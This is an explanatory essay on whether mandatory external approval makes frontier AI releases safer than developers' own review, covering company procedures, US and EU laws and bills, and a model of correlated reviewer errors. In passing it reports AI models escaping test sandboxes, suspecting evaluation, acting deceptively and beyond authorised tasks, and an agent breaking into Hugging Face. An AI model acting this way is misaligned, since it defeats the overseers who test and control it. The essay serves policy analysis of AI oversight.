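# Does mandatory external approval make AI deployments safer than internal review alone?

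## What internal review and external approval are

Companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, test each new model before deploying it and mostly decide for themselves whether it is safe enough. Suppose a company's safety staff have tested a new model and written up the results, and its executives have read them and agreed to release it. If an outside body also had to clear the model, what would that second clearance add?

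Internal review is the developer's own process for deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. External assessment is testing, audit or review by people outside the developer, whether or not they have any power over the decision. External approval is a rule that forbids the developer from deploying a model until an outside body has signed off, and a veto is that body's legal power to stop a deployment. A company can have extensive external assessment without any external approval, and this is roughly the position of the leading American developers.

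### How a developer reviews its own model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put most of its procedure in writing. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, lists four capabilities that call for stronger protection. The first two are helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and replacing the rare experts a team would need to design new ones. The third is a heavily used AI system's ability to sabotage the people who rely on it. The fourth is automating top-level research, especially AI research.

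Capability tests measure how close a model comes to these thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it published the results in its *System Card* (2026), a document of more than 300 pages. The two products are the same model in different configurations. Fable 5 went on general release with filters that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of vetted partners got Mythos 5 with the relevant filters lifted. Anthropic treated the underlying model as able to help with known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

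Safeguard tests measure how hard a model's filters are to break. Anthropic's staff, the UK AI Security Institute and bug bounty participants all attacked Fable 5's cybersecurity protections, and Anthropic concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but not impossible.

Other tests look at how the model behaves. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. The new model also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this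 makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The drop may therefore reflect better behaviour, or partly a better ability to spot tests. An outside tester running the same scenarios would face the same ambiguity.

The next step is a written assessment called a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It sets out the risks from the company's models and the state of its safeguards. A model significantly more capable than its predecessors gets a separate analysis on release. Experts inside the company draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment that follows from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees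 who appoint some of the company's directors, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

Outside reviewers have a small role in this process. The policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the published version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside commentary, describes the first condition as a very high bar. The trust can ask for a review at other times. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and may disagree publicly. They cannot stop a deployment, and because they receive the report at about the same time as the board, their comments will usually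 arrive after the chief executive has decided.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before employees may use it for practical work and another before the public may use it, and OpenAI has begun to write safety cases. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

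These two companies are not representative of the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most frameworks left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score. Still, outsiders cannot establish what internal review consists of at many developers.

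A developer also writes the standard that it applies to itself. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and then amended it four times in under five months. According to the policy's change log, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on May 26 to track the threat more closely (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it released Mythos 5 and judged that the model had not crossed that threshold. The dates prove nothing about motive, but the same company set the threshold and judged whether its model had crossed it. An approving body with its own standard would separate those two jobs. The log also contains self-reported lapses. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late and left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months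 to six.

### From voluntary testing to a veto

The weakest addition to internal review is voluntary outside testing, in which the developer invites the testers, agrees terms with them and decides what to do about their findings. In the United States, developers can submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, and can withdraw at any time (Sexton, *Check Before Launch*, 2026).

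Voluntary testing can still be extensive. The UK AI Security Institute, the evaluator Frontier Design and the nonprofit METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have had company hardware, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams since October 2026. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require narrow redactions. Like OpenAI, Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and those on its lowest tier of access need its permission to publish.

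Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want to make this kind of scrutiny routine. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, they define an audit as a thorough check by outsiders who can securely examine a company's confidential information. The auditors test whether what the company says about safety and security is true, and whether its models and working methods meet the standards that apply to them. They argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, given how self-assessment has fared in other industries. They also grade audits by how much confidence each kind can support. Their definition gives the auditor no power over a release. An outsider's access to information is separate from its authority to block a release, so a regime can be strong on one and weak on the other.

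A stronger step is mandatory testing without a veto. The law requires the developer to submit its model and the tester reports its findings, but the developer still decides whether to deploy. Approval with default release is stronger still. The outside body may refuse, but if it has not decided by a deadline, the developer may deploy. The strongest form is approval with a full veto, under which the developer cannot deploy until the outside body approves, however long that takes.

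Evidence about one of these steps rarely supports conclusions about another, though people often cite it that way. For example, moving from voluntary to mandatory testing changes who takes part. Companies that volunteer are probably more careful, so we can infer little from their good record about a developer that would rather not take part. Volunteers may also share more information than the law would require. A failure in voluntary testing also doesn't show that mandatory testing would fail, because a tester who missed a danger when the company withheld information might have found it with a legal right to demand that information.

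A veto has a separate effect from testing. If a tester finds a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, the testing made the release safer. A veto would have helped further only if the developer had been prepared to ship the flaw. Stories of outside testers catching problems are therefore good evidence for testing but very weak evidence for a power to block releases. The relevant cases for judging a veto are those in which the tester objected and the company went ahead anyway, or in which the prospect of a refusal changed what the company did.

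Default release and a full veto give different results only when the reviewer has not decided by the deadline, so the reviewer's resources determine how much the choice between them matters. If the reviewer has too few staff, default release lets models through unexamined, while a full veto in effect halts releases without anyone having voted for a moratorium. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers that too little for reliable, systematic assessment, so the difference matters in practice for the United States.

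### What would count as added safety

External approval should be judged by comparing internal review plus approval with internal review alone. Comparing approval with no review would overstate its benefit, since developers sometimes hold back their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the leap in its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found Astra more deceptive than its predecessor and prone to acting beyond its authorised tasks. If an approving body had existed and also refused Astra, its refusal would have added nothing to OpenAI's own decision.

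External approval can add safety only by catching models that are too dangerous to deploy but pass internal review. The outside body can stop such a model, send it back for repair, or clear it only for narrower use. The split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how wide the range of decisions between full approval and rejection is.

An external body is most likely to disagree with a company's internal review on close calls. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes Anthropic's threshold decisions as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. He thinks most of these judgments are right. On Mythos 5.2, he agreed with the company about novel biological weapons but disagreed sharply about the threshold for speeding up AI research. An approving body would sometimes disagree too, but this would improve safety only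 if the body were more likely to reject dangerous models than safe ones.

A false block occurs when an external approver stops a model that is in fact safe enough, and it can reduce safety as well as cost money. An engineer at Mozilla told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser compared with the model's previous version. A hold that covered Mozilla would have delayed the repairs. Any comparison should also count how external approval affects internal review. The company may prepare more carefully for an outside check, or its staff may begin to leave the hard questions to the approver.

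The effect of an approval rule also depends on which deployments it covers. Sexton's proposal would require approval for public release. Yet Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to be greatest in systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a model can do harm without ever reaching an outside customer. Approval at public release would come too late for internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model it built, so internal review would remain the only check.

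### The case for a mandatory check and the case against

In an August 2026 piece for the think tank Third Way, Sexton argues that the United States should vet its most powerful AI models before they reach the public, as it does cars, medicines and nuclear technology. He thinks voluntary testing will not last, because a developer can leave at any time. He says a model that fails the review should stay off the market.

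In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a May 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro argues that requiring government permission for a release turns technical decisions into political ones. He also argues that federal reviews move far more slowly than model development, and that anyone determined to misuse foreign models could still get them. He would rather Congress give CAISI more money to test models in cooperation with the companies.

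Both want CAISI to be better funded and government experts to examine frontier models. They differ on what should happen when the examiner and the developer disagree. Sexton writes that he does not want to give the government a "standing veto", which he thinks it already has in practice. But a rule that keeps a failed model off the market is a veto, whoever exercises it. He argues for such a rule mainly by analogy with other products, and he names no dangerous model that a developer cleared and a formal review would have stopped.

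Castro's case has a different gap. His safety argument depends on the claim that stopping an American model achieves little while comparable ones are available elsewhere, and he says little about whether a reviewer could recognise a dangerous model. The claim is a serious point about misuse, since an attacker who is refused one model can turn to another. It is much weaker when a model misbehaves on its own, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests, because the availability of rival models doesn't make that model safe to deploy.

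## How approval rules for AI models are built, and which exist

As of December 2026, none of the American or European regimes compared here requires developers to get external approval before releasing a frontier model. Some require developers to test their models or publish what they find. A few let a government halt a model if it has grounds to think the model is dangerous, as would the main bills in Congress. That power is narrower than the power to refuse any model that hasn't been shown to be safe.

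### The parts of an approval rule

An approval rule needs a test for which models must be reviewed. Legislators usually base it on the amount of computing used in training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that this measure is attractive because a developer can measure computing power and knows the figure before training starts. She also explains that it is only a rough screen, because a developer can keep a training run just under the threshold, better algorithms get more out of the same computing, and a little extra training afterwards can change what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this by counting later fine-tuning toward the total.

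De Mooy would use the number to decide whom to examine and dangerous-capability tests to decide what happens next. A trigger based on capabilities alone is awkward because someone, in practice the developer, must first test the model to find out whether it needs testing.

An approval rule also needs to specify which event triggers it. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a duty tied to deployment would not cover the company's own use. A separate clause therefore extends the bill's assessment duties to internal use. The bill also treats some changes to an existing model, such as releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), as modifications that call for a new review.

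Approval rules also differ in what evidence the reviewer gets. A reviewer who receives only the developer's write-up can check the reasoning but has to trust the facts, while one who has the model can run new tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block.

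An approval rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that its model is safe enough. A rule that lets a government halt dangerous models puts the burden on the government, which must show the danger. If the evidence is inconclusive, the model stays off the market under the first rule and is allowed under the second. The two rules could lead to opposite outcomes in a case like Anthropic's close judgment about Mythos 5 and novel weapons.

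The reviewer may be a government agency, a private firm that the government licenses, or an auditor the developer picks and pays. Any reviewer needs a deadline. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked another legal power and stated its reasons. How much this protects the developer depends on what can pause the deadline. A 30-day limit may last for months if the reviewer can pause it by asking for more evidence, but if nothing can pause it, the developer gains by answering slowly.

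De Mooy lists five possible outcomes of an approval decision: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay for more evidence, and restriction under a named legal authority. Limited deployment raises the problem of choosing who gets the model. By August 2026 about 100 organisations had early access through the US government's informal process, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

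Finally, a block can take effect before or after an appeal. If it takes effect before, the model stays off the market while the parties argue, and a mistaken block causes needless delay. If the government must win its case first, the model stays in use until then, and a dangerous one can do harm. Publishing the model's weights makes this risk much worse, since nobody can recall the copies.

### The regimes and proposals side by side

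| Regime or proposal | What triggers it | Who reviews, and what | Time limit and default | Who can block, and appeal | Kind of rule, and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (US) | A developer agrees to take part | CAISI tests the model, often with safeguards reduced | The developer decides when to release | Nobody | Voluntary testing; in operation |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 (US) | "Covered frontier models", on unpublished criteria | Federal agencies, with access to the model | Up to 30 days; no published rule on expiry | Nobody under the order itself | Voluntary testing; in effect, framework secret |
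| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large developers of highly capable models | State officials, mainly from the developer's own disclosures | No wait before release | No pre-release veto | Mandatory disclosure and reporting; enacted |
| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The developer assesses; the European Commission may run its own evaluation | No wait before release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model; EU courts hear challenges | Mandatory testing and disclosure, with a power to block; enforceable since August 2026 |
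| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for bigger companies | Licensed private assessors, with unredacted records | Reports at least every six months; no wait before release | The Commerce Secretary; hearing, then court | Mandatory assessment plus emergency stop; in committee, under revision |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers | Registered evaluators whom the companies pay | 72 hours to report an imminent risk; no wait before release | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Mandatory assessment plus court-ordered stop; a circulating draft |
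| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Systems above a training-cost and a revenue threshold | The Homeland Security Department, from incident reports | 15 days to report an incident | The Homeland Security Department | Emergency stop; in committee |

### What is in force

The CAISI agreements are the oldest working arrangement in the United States. On May 5, 2026, NIST, the Commerce Department institute that houses CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements allow evaluators from other agencies to take part and support testing in classified settings. NIST expects the work to inform the government and drive "voluntary product improvements", but the companies still decide whether to release their models.

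In the same month, the White House considered and then dropped an order to vet frontier models in the style of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so the same rule for AI would have required developers to get external approval before releasing a model.

The order that President Trump signed on June 2 sets up voluntary review instead of mandatory external approval. According to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), federal agencies had 60 days to define a category of "covered frontier models" with serious cybersecurity implications. Developers may then ask whether a model falls into the category and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The final text forbids the agencies to turn the framework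 into mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

The companies may still feel they have little choice. Security executives told TechTarget that customers and federal buyers could come to expect a completed review. A developer could resist that commercial pressure if it were willing to lose the business, but De Mooy describes stronger pressure. She writes that in the eight weeks after the order, the process ran informally, on government pressure and the companies' guess that resisting would be worse for them than complying. She adds that an export-control order kept Anthropic's frontier models offline for 19 days during that time, so a government can evidently block a model through a law unrelated to the review.

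The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy accepts that the test methods should stay classified but sees no reason to hide which categories of capability trigger a review. She points out that export controls have long combined public thresholds with secret assessment methods. Without figures on how many models the agencies reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the agencies decided, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews made any release safer. The administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

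The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on September 29, has four layers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These are internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The external layer marks a change in the administration's attitude. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. But the accord carries no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. A company could comply by choosing its own auditor, and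 could release the model regardless of the auditor's findings.

State laws go further than the federal measures in that they are mandatory. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, published while SB 53 was still a bill, describes its main requirements: developers of highly capable models must publish safety policies and risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments confidentially and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is broadly similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. None of the three laws requires a state official to approve a model before its release.

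The EU's AI Act comes closer to giving a regulator a veto. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU market. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. Article 93 lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

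Even so, a developer in Europe does not need the Commission's permission to launch. The Act's code of practice, a voluntary 2025 document that gives developers one way to show compliance, asks signatories to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model around the time of release. It also asks them to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or the developer searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The developer still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The European system therefore combines mandatory scrutiny with an outside power to block, but a model can be sold unless the Commission chooses to use that power.

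### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It is the most detailed proposal in the United States, and several of its parts look like approval on a first reading.

The bill places its heaviest duties on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor gets unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It reports to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the assessor has seven more to give an opinion on whether that is enough, but none of these steps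 delays a release.

Under the standard that assessors apply, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent assessors could disagree widely about that, since the benefits of a new general-purpose model are about as hard to estimate as the dangers. The FRONTIER Act gives assessors a reason to report weaknesses and recommend fixes. The department must revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short of the standard, unless the assessor had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

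The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to file the required responses, but no specific penalty for rejecting a recommended fix. It leaves the department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, so the assessors' practical authority would depend heavily on regulations that do not exist yet.

Two other provisions concern release directly. A developer must publish a report on a new model before deploying it "or concurrently with" deployment, so no waiting period is required between the two. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the department. This resembles a licence, but the company gets the statement on file by paying a fee and submitting details such as its address, major owners and contact person, without having to show that a model is safe.

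Section 8 of the bill lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, serious misconduct by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

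The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, though the Secretary may skip this step if the danger is too immediate. After receiving the order, the developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government must show adequate evidence for the order. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A developer that requests a hearing on the tenth day might not get a decision until the fortieth, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires.

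A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Except for constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order is issued, so a mistaken order could keep a model off the market for about six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

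This lets the Secretary block a model, even for internal use. Unlike external approval, though, it allows a developer to release a model unless the Secretary acts. Every order also expires unless the Secretary acts again, so an understaffed department would let models through.

The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer cite that risk to impose an informal hold, but they might still be able to restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival.

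The July text would not create external approval, and it would also stop states from writing their own approval rules. Section 9 bars new state obligations on third-party assessment, defined to include any requirement that a developer obtain certification "or other approval" as a condition of release. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace. It also criticises the bill for leaving out an earlier draft's whistleblower protections, since an employee who reported a danger through the bill's confidential channel could still lose their job.

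That part of the bill is now in dispute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. In a summary issued on November 19, she proposed making the federal rules a minimum and keeping stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but the revised text had not appeared a week later. If that change survives, a state could presumably still require external approval.

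### Other proposals for a power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June 2026 for a government power to block or reverse releases. In October, Anthropic began circulating a bill among lawmakers. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* gives the threshold as an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, but the two texts differ over who must be convinced and when, which shows how much depends on the wording of such a power.

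Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can stop a model and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department must first ask a federal judge to order the suspension, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose comments thezvi reprints, says the court would owe the department no deference. He says the department would also have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. He thinks this might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, partly because the draft would also take away powers that state courts now have.

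Requiring a court order before a model can be blocked would help guard against political abuse. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but "pretty reasonable", points out that broad rulemaking and shutdown powers are the ones a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse. Anthropic has some reason to worry, since it had to suspend its own most advanced models in June. The concern is serious, but a short deadline for judicial review after the block would also limit abuse, without leaving a dangerous model running while lawyers prepared their case.

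Bullock's criticism of the auditing rules is harder to answer. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and companies could pay them directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. He expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. thezvi called the whole proposal unacceptable, but he had not yet read the text and relied on people who had.

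The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, is simpler. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it, in which an agent built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing.

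Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it combined a legal duty of care with a power to block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Like an approval rule, this puts some of the burden of proof on the developer. It would be an approval rule only if the developer had to supply the proof, and the secretary had to accept it, before release.

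Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. The body would have the power of approval only if developers could not release a model that failed its standards. Otherwise, its verdict would inform customers and regulators, much as an audit does.

Among the American proposals, only the abandoned FDA-style order and Sexton's plan to keep failed models off the market would require external approval. To do the same, the FRONTIER Act would have to forbid release without an assessor's certificate and change what assessors review and when. Under the bill, they examine a company's framework and practices on a cycle of up to six months, whereas an approver would have to decide on each model, on a schedule that follows the developer's launches. The bill would also need a deadline for each decision and a rule for what happens if the assessor misses it.

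Congress is not close to agreeing on AI rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package. Bills not passed by January 3 will lapse with the current Congress, and Democrats will then control both chambers. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on what could pass. The leading ideas it lists are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports, transparency rules and a kill switch, but not mandatory approval before release.

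## How many dangerous models a second review can catch

No approval rule is yet in force in the United States or Europe, so there is no record of dangerous models stopped. We can still roughly calculate how many such a rule could stop, based on how often each reviewer misses a danger and how often both miss the same one.

### The chance that both reviews fail

Among models that really are too dangerous to deploy, let m1 be the share that internal review passes, and let m2 be the share that the approver would pass if it saw them all. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the share that both pass is m1·m2.

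Mistakes usually do have something to do with each other, so the formula needs a second term. Let A equal 1 when internal review misses the danger and 0 when it catches it, and define B the same way for the approver. A has average m1 and variance m1(1−m1), and B has average m2 and variance m2(1−m2). The product A·B equals 1 only when both reviewers miss, so its average is the probability we want. The covariance of A and B is that average minus m1·m2. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

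Chance that both miss = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

Suppose, for illustration, that internal review misses 20% of dangerous models and the approver misses 30%. Out of 100 dangerous models, 20 get past internal review, and the approver's value depends on how many of those 20 it stops.

| Correlation between misses (r) | Dangerous models both reviews miss, out of 100 | Models the approver stops, out of the 20 that passed internal review |
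|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 14 (70%) |
| 0.25 | about 11 | about 9 (47%) |
| 0.5 | about 15 | about 5 (24%) |
| 0.76 | about 20 | almost none |

The approver catches 70% of all dangerous models in every row, but at a correlation of 0.5 it catches only 24% of the ones that internal review let through. The two reviewers can't both miss more than the 20 models that the company missed, so r can't exceed 0.76 with these miss rates, and the table stops there.

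A less accurate approver can therefore stop more dangerous models than a more accurate one. An approver that caught half of all dangerous models, with mistakes independent of the company's, would stop 10 of the 20. That is twice as many as an approver that caught 70% but whose mistakes had a correlation of 0.5 with the company's.

A correlation measured at one developer also can't be carried over to another, because its effect depends on how many dangerous models the developer's own review misses. At r = 0.2, an approver that catches 70% of all dangerous models stops about 52% of those missed by a company that misses 20%, but only about 30% of those missed by a company that misses 5%.

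### The price in false blocks

A model, whether dangerous or safe, is deployed only if both reviewers pass it. Suppose internal review wrongly stops 5% of safe models and the external approver wrongly stops 10%. If those errors are independent, 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of safe models are deployed and the other 14.5% are wrongly blocked.

Overlap also reduces the number of extra false blocks. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers' false blocks, the combined rate is about 11%. In this example, though, overlap reduces the benefit of the second review more than it reduces false blocks. The approver stops about 5 extra dangerous models per 100 instead of 14, but still adds about 6 false blocks per 100 safe models instead of 9.5. In practice the two correlations may differ, because two reviewers could miss the same dangers but raise false alarms about different models.

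*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) models this trade-off in organisations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In what it calls a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two screeners in a row accept it, while in a polyarchy either screener can accept it alone. If a screener accepts a project of value x with probability p(x), a hierarchy accepts it with probability p(x)² and a polyarchy with probability p(x)(2 − p(x)). The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects and fewer good ones than the polyarchy, wherever one draws the line between good and bad.

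External approval turns a single screener into a hierarchy, which rejects every project that the two reviewers disagree about. Sah and Stiglitz show that this helps only if such projects do more harm than good on average, which depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of error is. A second approval is therefore worth more when a larger share of the candidate models is dangerous.

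They then let the screeners choose how strict to be. Each screener in a hierarchy sets a laxer bar than one in a polyarchy, because it knows that the other also checks. The hierarchy then no longer necessarily rejects more bad projects. Developers might likewise relax their own checks, and the calculations above don't account for this because they hold m1 fixed.

Requiring five consents might be safer than requiring two, but Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, treat the number of reviewers as something to optimise, because each extra evaluation uses resources and gives good projects another chance to be rejected.

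The basic model also assumes that the two screeners err independently for a project of a given value. Engineers who build safety-critical software have tested a similar assumption.

### Why separate reviewers miss the same dangers

When a model needs external as well as internal approval, either reviewer can stop it, so a dangerous model gets through only if both miss the danger. A nuclear plant's protection system may work the same way, with two channels running different programs, either of which can shut the reactor down. The system fails only if both programs fail when a shutdown is needed. Engineers had hoped that if separate teams wrote the programs without talking to each other, the programs would fail independently.

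*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases each. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups did worse than some single versions. In a different experiment, a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures.

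The standard explanation comes from a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee, and it applies even if the teams don't copy each other. Some inputs are harder than others. An input that makes one program fail is more likely to be hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. In the model, the chance that both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. Littlewood and colleagues give a contrived example in which a single program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, both programs would fail on about 0.003% of demands, but the model gives 0.37%, more than a hundred times higher.

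The same mechanism can produce the correlation of 0.5 used above. Suppose that 80 of the 100 dangerous models have ordinary flaws and 20 have hidden flaws, which current tests rarely expose. Internal review misses 5% of the ordinary flaws and 80% of the hidden ones, and the approver misses 15% and 90%. Their overall miss rates are again 20% and 30%. Suppose also that neither reviewer influences the other and that their mistakes are independent within each group. They then both miss an average of 0.6 models with ordinary flaws and 14.4 with hidden ones, for a total of 15 out of 100, as in the table.

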